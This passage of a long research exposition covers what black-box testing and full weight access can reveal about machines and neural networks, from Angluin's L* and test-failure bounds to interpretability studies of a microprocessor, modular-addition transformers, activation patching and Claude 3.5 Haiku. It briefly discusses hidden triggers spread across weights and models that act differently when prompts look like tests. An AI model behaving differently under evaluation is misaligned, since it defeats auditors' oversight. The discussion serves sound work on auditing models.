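Later research on learning showed that the effort required depends heavily on what the investigator may ask. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proposed L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from the answers to two kinds of question. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* explain that the learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular sequence, which is an ordinary black-box test. The learner can also propose a complete machine and ask a "teacher" whether it is equivalent to the real one. If it isn't, the teacher provides a sequence on which the two disagree.

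The learner keeps a table with a row for each sequence that brings the machine to some state and a column for each ending she could add. Each cell records whether the machine accepts the sequence followed by the ending. If two rows differ anywhere, their sequences must lead to different states. She keeps testing until adding any one symbol to a known sequence gives a row she already has. The table then describes a complete machine, and she asks whether it is the right one. After each wrong guess, she receives a sequence that exposes at least one state she had missed, so she needs at most n guesses for a machine with n states.

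With the combination lock, her first guess would be a machine that never opens. The teacher has to reply with a sequence that opens the lock, and the shortest one is the combination itself. She can then fill in the rest of the table with fewer than 500 ordinary tests, and her second guess will be correct. She avoids searching a million combinations only because the teacher already knows the right one.

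Neither kind of question is enough alone. By Moore's second result, ordinary tests can never identify a machine of unknown size. According to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, a learner who can only ask whether her guesses are right cannot learn every such machine in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. L* uses both kinds of question and runs in polynomial time. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that the algorithm has many applications, including the design and verification of systems.

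Nobody can act as the teacher for a large language model. A developer who could say whether a proposed description of the model was right for every possible prompt would not need an outside investigator. An investigator can instead test a guess on random inputs. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares equivalence questions with a standard of this sort from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which requires the learner to be probably approximately correct. The learner's guess may be wrong on a small share of inputs, and there may be a small chance that it is wrong on more because the sample was unrepresentative.

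A false description of the lock easily passes random tests. If she guesses that the lock never opens and tries 10,000 random combinations, there is a 99 percent chance that she will find no error. Her guess does well by Valiant's standard because it is wrong about only one combination in a million, but that combination opens the door, so the error may matter a great deal to the owner of what is behind it.

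Sometimes even this standard cannot be met. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989) that, if certain ciphers are secure, no efficient method can learn from random examples to predict every finite-state machine's answers even slightly better than guessing. They proved the same for some simple circuits that resemble neural networks.

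Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages of her own as she likes, and each one gives her a coded message and its meaning. If she could learn from these examples to predict what the decrypting machine does, she would have broken the cipher.

The result depends on these ciphers being secure, which nobody has proved. It also applies to a learner who is given random examples, whereas L* lets her choose her tests and check her guesses. And it shows only that some machines are hard to learn. There is no proof that networks trained on ordinary text are as hard to learn as machines built around a secret key, and researchers have recovered some facts about commercial models from their outputs alone.

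### What a clean run of tests establishes

Investigators often don't need to identify the whole machine. Ashby described an astrophysicist who wants to know what a cluster of 20,000 stars will do. A full answer would fill many volumes with numerical tables, and he would then realise that he only wanted to know whether the cluster would contract into a ball or spread out into a disc. Ashby also advised experimenters who can't predict a box's individual steps to check whether they can predict its averages. This is good advice for testing language models, because they usually choose their words partly at random.

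Random tests can put an upper limit on how often a model fails. Suppose the model fails on a share p of the relevant inputs, and a tester draws n of these inputs at random. The chance that she sees no failure is (1 − p)^n, which is below 5 percent if p is greater than about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) So after n tests without a failure, she can put the failure rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. For 10,000 tests, that limit is about 0.03 percent. With one failure in n tests, the limit would be about 4.7/n.

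This calculation doesn't depend on the number of states or weights, so it works equally well for a turnstile and for the largest language model. An investigator who understands nothing about a model's computation can therefore make a precise and justified claim about the model.

But the claim may be weaker than it looks. If people send a chatbot 100 million messages a day, a failure rate of 0.03 percent means 30,000 failures a day. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean tests, and she would have to recognise any failure that occurred in them.

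The limit also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If all 10,000 prompts were in English, they put no limit on the failure rate in Welsh. After 10,000 failed random attempts on the combination lock, a tester can report that a random attempt opens it less than 0.03 percent of the time, but a thief who knows the combination will open it every time. People who try to misuse a chatbot choose their prompts to make it fail, so a tester can't treat those prompts as a random sample of everyday use. And if a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, even a very long run of tests without a failure may give no assurance about its ordinary behaviour.

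### When the investigator can open the machine

Moore's theorems are about sealed machines, and most of the limits no longer apply once someone removes the casing. She can read the present state directly, without pressing buttons that destroy evidence. She can find a hidden counter and see whether the box contains a wheel or a coil. She can read the lock's combination from six of the seventy entries in its table of rules, without trying a single sequence. She can also run the decrypting machine or take the key out of it, so she doesn't have to learn it from examples.

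With a neural network she gains less. The weights determine every output, so she knows exactly which machine she has and can rule out Moore's other machines with longer counters. But the weights are not a table of states. A secret trigger may be spread over millions of them and not be visible in any single one, and finding an input that produces a given output can still take an impractical amount of computation. An aircraft collision-avoidance network shows how much a proof can help with this and when a proof requires too much computation.

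The 3/n rule applies to random tests whether the machine is open or sealed. Access helps because she no longer has to choose her tests at random. She can look for inputs that strongly activate a suspicious part of the network, or raise the probability of a bad answer step by step. This can give her a sign that she is getting closer, like the click that the lock didn't make.

All of this applies only to the copy that the auditor opened. She may inspect a model's weights in March, and the public service may be running an altered version in April. She can compare the two versions' answers, but she is then testing a sealed machine again, and no finite number of matching answers will prove that the versions are the same. To settle the question, she would need access to the system that the service is running.

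## A microprocessor and an arithmetic network, both recorded in full

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) could record everything that happened in a computer chip and change any part of it, but their methods fell far short of explaining how the chip works. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had the same access to a small neural network and worked out how it adds two numbers. Both teams had full access and complete data, so something else must explain their different results.

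### Three games and 3,510 transistors

To try the methods of neuroscience on a system people already understand, Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The team also wrote a simulator that reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, generating about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

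Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a substitute for an animal's behaviour. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip only started each game up. Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by damaging its transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on, and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

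Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Damaging any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Damaging any of the rest made no difference. A neuroscientist who got similar results from a brain might report that she had found the parts responsible for a single game, such as Donkey Kong.

But no part of the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. The game is a list of instructions in memory. The chip fetches an instruction, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and fetches the next one. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that, before its first frame, uses an instruction that needs a certain transistor in the adding circuit. Damaging that transistor will stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games. The transistor still just helps carry a digit in a sum, and any other program that used the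 instruction would need it too.

Jonas and Kording's results were all correct. They could say whether each of the three games would start without any given transistor. In this report's terms, they had investigated the chip quite thoroughly without making it more interpretable.

Jonas and Kording also applied the usual methods for analysing brain recordings, and many of the results resembled those from real brains. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the examples they picked out have no direct connection with brightness. Regions of the chip showed rhythmic activity, which was a by-product of the computation. A program that grouped transistors by their wiring found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

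Two of the methods did find real features of the chip. One tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for Pitfall it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers. Another summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Some of these followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, which is useful to know but doesn't explain how the chip adds.

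### Whether the test was fair

Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods, and there are good reasons not to draw broader conclusions from it. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* uses the study to illustrate the shortcomings of disturbing one element at a time. Damage in one place often has effects far away, and people too readily assume that enough single perturbations will solve this problem. For example, two transistors that can replace each other would both look unnecessary if disturbed one at a time. An experimenter could test the transistors in pairs, but there are about 6.2 million pairs, and the number of possible groups of any size has 1,057 digits.

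The games were also a poor choice of behaviour. Even starting one up uses many different operations, so it is hard to tell from a failure to draw the first frame which operation went wrong. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single operation, or controlled exactly which instructions it executed. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using badly chosen behaviours in perturbation experiments than against such experiments in general.

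Damage to larger parts is sometimes easier to interpret. In Brown's 2014 fable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. All the ones with no picture have a damaged video card, and she rightly infers that a computer needs its video card to display anything. Brown still asks whether she understands how the computer works. Jonas and Kording allow that damaging the whole graphics chip might separate its function from others, but they don't count knowing where a function is located as understanding it.

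"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" concedes at length that a brain is very different from a processor. But it argues that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study, since the chip is far smaller, has only one kind of part and behaves the same way every time.

Perhaps the most important objection to the microprocessor study is that Jonas and Kording knew how the chip works but used this knowledge only to judge their results. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had started out knowing that the chip contains them. Nanda and colleagues had a somewhat similar advantage when they studied the arithmetic network.

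### A sum done with angles

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network that chatbots use, to do clock arithmetic. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 − 12 = 3. Their "clock" had 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the others right as well, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

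Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a cosine and a sine. It then combines the two angles x and y using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Ten o'clock is 300 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. Five hours is 150 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for the sum, which is an angle of 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The network never has to subtract 12, because an angle that goes past 360 degrees starts again from zero.

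The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. Three o'clock scores 1, two and four o'clock score 0.87, and nine o'clock scores −1, so the network outputs three.

One such clock isn't enough for 113 hours, because neighbouring hours are only 3.2 degrees apart and an answer one hour off would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. So the network uses several clocks whose hands move at different speeds. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely had five, and one hour moved their hands by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 3.2 degrees. Numbers that are close together on one clock are far apart on another, so if the five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer after it scores about −2.

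The researchers called these speeds frequencies and tested their account by removing them. The network could have used 56 frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the network's output made its error much larger, while removing any of the other 51 did not increase it. Keeping only 40 components of the output, all belonging to the five frequencies, reduced the error by 70 percent. Deleting the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the activations that determine the output raised the error from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing (4.73).

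These experiments resemble the damage to the chip, but Nanda and colleagues predicted in advance which removals would hurt the network's performance and which would be harmless, so the results could have proved their account wrong. They also removed frequencies, which nobody would find by examining the network's neurons one by one, since each frequency involves many neurons.

The explanation also helped them investigate training, because they could measure how well the network did at each point with only the five frequencies, or without them. The angle method had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network's answers to new sums were still mostly wrong. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised answers. They couldn't have found this by testing the network's answers alone. But Nanda and colleagues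 say that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that they still couldn't predict when such a sudden improvement would happen.

### A second way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a 59-hour clock and found that some of them use a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues had found. They named the earlier method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

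A network that uses the Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 2 and 10 + 5 both give 3, and the halfway points of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the same line through the centre. So the network can find the answer by detecting which line the point falls on, or which pair of thin, opposite pizza slices it falls in.

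The Pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The halfway point is the centre of the circle for both 2 and 8 and 1 and 7, although the sums are 10 and 8. Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. The score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. They isolated single circles in a network they suspected of using the Pizza method. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. The network got only 33 percent of sums right with one circle, and made up for this by using several circles with different weak spots.

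Which method a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different places in its input. Strong attention favoured the Clock and weak attention the Pizza, and some networks may have used a mixture. Most of the networks used neither method. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34 percent arranged the numbers in circles, and of those with two to four layers only 6 to 12 percent did. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of the rest to others. The successful 2023 analysis therefore explained how certain networks add, and someone with a new network would have to check whether it is one of them.

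More recently, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract one, related to an old theorem about remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11. Similarly, though less strictly, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and a handful of groups together identify it.

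McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of several designs, with one to four layers. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently. Their account may well be right, but they also report that an earlier theory of this kind, covering both addition and the reordering of lists, failed when other researchers re-examined networks trained to reorder lists.

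### How many explanations fit one network

Zhong and colleagues found different methods in different networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether even a single network has only one correct explanation. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

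Researchers often start by finding a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what each neuron in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They could read each circuit as an average of about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Other researchers start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons whose states match its steps. They test the match by changing those neurons and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, and the other checks whether only the left input is 1 or only the right one is. Both passed the test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

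| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median number of explanations, starting from circuits | Median number, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of circuit explanations and algorithm matches. But no network in the size experiment had only one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match to an algorithm. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

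Some of these numbers probably reflect the tests more than the networks. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself isn't necessarily the one the whole network relies on. XOR also has only four input combinations, which provide little evidence to separate the candidates. But the test that starts from algorithms does involve changing the network, and 159 matches still passed it. Méloux and colleagues admit that large models may be different, and say that anyone who thinks so should show why.

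Some evidence suggests that the problem extends to language models. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) took groups of 12 neurons in three small language models and tested the effect of changing each of the 4,096 subsets of each group. Changing the whole group switched the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the answer alone.

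Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single underlying explanation, and that a researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. They could be right even if current tests can't identify that explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify leaving any part out. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), an explanation can only pass or fail this kind of standard, so the standard can't show that one incomplete explanation is better than another.

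### What made the difference

The study of the addition network succeeded and the study of the chip didn't, even though the network has about 226,000 weights and the chip has only 3,510 transistors. But the network's task was simpler. It performs one operation, in one pass, on inputs that researchers can list in full. Jonas and Kording had wished for a chip that would repeat a single operation, and Nanda and colleagues started with the equivalent.

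They also knew what the network was computing and had the mathematics to describe it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much this matters, using a one-layer transformer that multiplies on the same 113-hour clock. When researchers analysed multiplication networks with the tools that had worked for addition, they found a mixture of all the frequencies, and multiplication seemed to use a different method that was harder to understand.

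The paper argues that they had used the wrong tool. If each number is written as a power of the same fixed number, multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents. On a seven-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups. Finding this took a better idea of what to look for, but no additional access or data.

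In both the chip and the network, the obstacle was mainly a lack of the right concepts. Full access lets an investigator reject wrong ideas quickly, but somebody still has to think of the right one, and several ideas may pass the same tests. Whether that matters depends on what she wants to know. If she only wants to know whether the addition network is correct, she can run all 12,769 sums without an explanation. If she wants to know which sums will fail first when part of the network is damaged, she has to know whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. She can't run every input through a language model, so she may have to rely on an explanation to predict what it will do on inputs she hasn't tested. Two explanations that agree on every test so far may make different predictions about those inputs.

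## Perturbation experiments on a working language model

Researchers can't list all of a language model's inputs, as they could for the addition network, and no textbook formulas describe what the model does. They usually start with one answer to one prompt and use perturbation experiments to find which parts of the model that answer depends on.

### Copying one activation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the standard experiment. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". She runs the model on the first (the clean prompt) and saves its activations. She runs it on the second (the altered prompt) and records the output. Then she runs the altered prompt again, but replaces the activation at one place in the network with the one saved from the clean run. The rest of the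 model runs as usual, and she measures how far the answer has moved from Paris towards Rome.

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token. The researcher can subtract the logit for Paris from the logit for Rome. Suppose the result is 3.0 on the clean run, −2.0 on the altered run and 1.5 after patching. The share of the difference that the patch restored is

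(1.5 − (−2.0)) / (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 0.7

or 70 percent. In terms of probability, Rome was about 20 times as likely as Paris on the clean run, Paris was about 7 times as likely as Rome on the altered run, and Rome was about 4.5 times as likely as Paris after the patch.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because the same contribution from one part of the model can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But when a patch is meant to change the model's answer from Paris to Rome, it can also improve the logit difference by damaging the model, which lowers the score for Paris without raising the score for Rome. Checking the two scores separately helps detect this.

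Percentages from different places can add up to far more than 100, so the 70 percent is also not a share of the total computation. An activation late in the network already contains the results of earlier steps, so copying it may restore the whole answer, and copying one of the earlier activations may restore most of it too.

The parts of the model that the experiment can find depend on the pair of prompts. Comparing the Colosseum and Louvre prompts helps the researcher locate the parts that deal with the landmark, but not the parts that recognise English, because both prompts are in English. To find those, she could compare the Colosseum prompt with an Italian translation.

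She can also patch in the other direction, copying an activation from the altered run into the clean one. This tests whether the model needs the original activation, whereas patching from the clean run into the altered one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. The two tests can give very different results. If either of two parts can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the job needs both parts, breaking either one ruins the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

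### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran perturbation experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Single neurons are rarely meaningful units, so the researchers first trained a more readable substitute for part of the model.

In a transformer, attention alternates with layers of neurons that process the information at each token. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced these neurons with 30 million artificial ones, called features. They trained the features to reproduce the neurons' output while keeping nearly all of them at zero, so that only about 235 were active per token on average. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers labelled the features by reading the texts that activated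 them most.

The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms that make up the difference and copy the attention patterns from the original model. With these fixed, a feature's direct contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. For example, a Texas feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin" would add 2 to that feature's input. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the words of the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the least important ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. People then group similar features by hand.

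Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. The graph suggested that it did some of both. One path ran from Dallas to Texas and then, together with the word "capital", to Austin, while a shortcut skipped the Texas step.

The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something else. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

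The last result is the most convincing. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but random damage is very unlikely to produce the capital of the state that the researchers had just inserted. They had also chosen their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. The changes in other features are weaker evidence, because the method holds some activations fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

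The researchers used the same approach to find out when Haiku chooses a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". The same kind of change at other tokens did not affect the last word. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

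Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one token to another.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the substitute imitates a smaller model with 18 layers. After they removed the easiest test prompts, the substitute without the correction terms predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of the rest. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect they measured when they removed the first feature. So a graph is a good source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis still has to be tested on the original model.

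### When another part takes over

Even a carefully planned perturbation can give the wrong idea of what a part of a model does. The best-known examples come from GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", it predicts "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, but when the researchers disabled them, other heads took over this task.

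When one part of a model is removed, other parts can act as backups and compensate for the loss. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. At that rate, removing a part that normally adds 1.0 to the score would lower the score by only 0.3, so the part would appear to add only 0.3.

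*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured each head's effect on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In the altered prompts all three names were different, so no repeated name could help the model choose. Copying the clean activation of one name mover into the altered run raised the score by 2.575, the largest increase for any head. Copying its altered activation into the clean run lowered the score by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. A researcher who ran only the second test would have thought this head fairly unimportant.

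Besides patching in both directions, researchers can disable the suspected main parts together and then measure the others again. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the contribution of one backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another head, which had been lowering the score by 0.36, now raised it by 0.24. But three other heads that researchers had classed as backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so the label was partly wrong. This check requires a good guess about which parts to disable together.

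### Effects that belong to groups

Compensation is one example of a wider problem, which is that the effect of changing several parts together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues overwrote all 144 heads with activations from the altered prompt, the score fell by 3.68 on average, compared with 4.75 when they overwrote only the 26 heads in the circuit. Overwriting all the heads lowered the score less in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

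The other 118 heads account for this. Disabling them lowers the score by 1.44 while the circuit is working, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is disabled, because they then push the model towards the wrong name. Testing the heads one at a time could not have revealed this change.

As with the chip's transistors, there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form about 2 × 10^43 possible sets, and the model is tiny by current standards. Even testing each part of a large model alone takes a separate run for every part and every prompt. Faster approximations exist, but those tried in *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, did not find circuits that accounted reasonably well for the models' performance.

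Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a warning sign that requires less work: subtract a part's effect in one direction of patching from its effect in the other. For the name mover, this gives 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. If the result is close to zero, the part's effect doesn't depend much on the state of the rest of the model. If it is far from zero, researchers can't rely on the single result. But the measure covers the rest of the model as a whole, so they still need group tests to find out which other parts are involved.

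A researcher can also reduce interactions by choosing prompts that are nearly identical. In a task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, patching in either direction gave almost the same ranking of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.996. In the task with John and Mary, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in a larger version of GPT-2. But very similar prompts can hide relevant heads. For example, the heads that help detect a repeated name stand out only when the altered prompt has no repeated name.

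Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a network whose organisation he knew and used the results of some perturbations to predict the effects of others he had not yet tried. Raising the number of pairs of parts tested from 4 to 56 reduced the average prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The pair tests reliably identified parts that could replace each other, but not parts that have an effect only in combination.

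*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces a newer method that tries to account for interactions while ranking all of a model's components in a single run. Researchers often check such methods on transformers compiled from ordinary programs, because they then know the right answer. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such transformers, so a method could do well on these and still fail on a trained model.

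### States the model never reaches

An edit may also put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. The experiment then shows what the model does in that state, which may have little to do with how it normally works. In the Haiku study, for instance, the researchers suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which the features never have in ordinary use.

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in Haiku while it was adding 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as though it were adding 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final digit 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers. The 91 might be a clue to how Haiku adds, or it might be a product of the unnatural state created by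 the suppression.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared natural and edited activations for three popular kinds of intervention. In each case, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This happened even with methods whose edits change behaviour as researchers predict, so a successful prediction does not prove that the edited activations were realistic.

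Other researchers can make the same comparison before interpreting a result. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend copying activations from real prompts rather than setting them to zero, because zero is an arbitrary value. This makes unnatural states less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a patched run still combines activations that never occurred together.

### Hypotheses that fit any network

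In the previous section, 159 ways of matching the small XOR network to an algorithm passed the tests. For a language model, the number can grow without limit if researchers have enough freedom in how they interpret the activations.

Researchers need some freedom in how they look for a concept, because it may be spread over many neurons. A common approach is to train a program that translates the activations at one layer into a new set of numbers, one of which is supposed to stand for, say, the repeated name. The researchers replace that number with its value from another prompt, translate the numbers back into activations and let the model continue. If the output changes as their proposed algorithm predicts, the trial counts as a success.

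*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then still contain all the information in the input, so a complicated enough translation can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

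Researchers matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for the task with John and Mary, and the match succeeded in 100 percent of trials. They could also match the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

Most researchers limit the translation in advance to linear ones, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Sutter and colleagues accept that this avoids the problem, but it relies on models storing information linearly, and there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored differently. Researchers who relax the limit to capture those concepts have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

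Their experiment with random weights also suggests a useful control. If a translation works equally well on an untrained network, its success on a trained network isn't evidence of what that network has learned. The complexity of the translation may also be informative, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed.

### What one result is worth

Despite these difficulties, the Sacramento experiment established that, on this prompt, a particular change to this model's activations changed its answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Anyone with the same access could repeat the experiment, and nobody has to understand the model's millions of other features to accept the result.

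Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, rely on an account of causation in which one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. A researcher can establish this kind of causation without knowing how the rest of the model works.

Showing that Haiku represents Texas requires more. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes conditions similar to the three that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapted from Harding, and adds that using the information must enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt.

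The Sacramento answer is good evidence that the Texas features help cause the model's output, because the output changed in a way that fits the edit. Checking whether the result is robust requires tests with other places and wordings. Lindsey and colleagues tried other places and sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not an American state. This suggests that the mechanism is less general than "find the region, then name its capital".

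Negative results are weaker evidence than positive ones, because another part of the model may have taken over from the one a researcher disabled. A search that finds no dangerous reasoning is also weak evidence of safety. Lindsey and colleagues say it would justify only "a very modest update", since their method could easily have missed the relevant computation. An auditor who finds no hidden objective has the same problem.

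### Whether to aim for full understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation from its parts. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it might produce something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers) that the field deserved fewer resources and probably wouldn't succeed.

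One of their arguments is that an explanation short enough for a person to use must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model.

This is a strong argument against expecting a complete explanation that anyone could hold in mind, but a weaker one against partial explanations. Even if a model is impossible to summarise, its answer about Dallas can depend on its Texas features. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, though, that someone who understands many typical cases may still be badly wrong about a rare one.

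Their other main argument is based on the field's record. They cite saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision. In 2020, researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values and found that the maps barely changed. They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. Researchers took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

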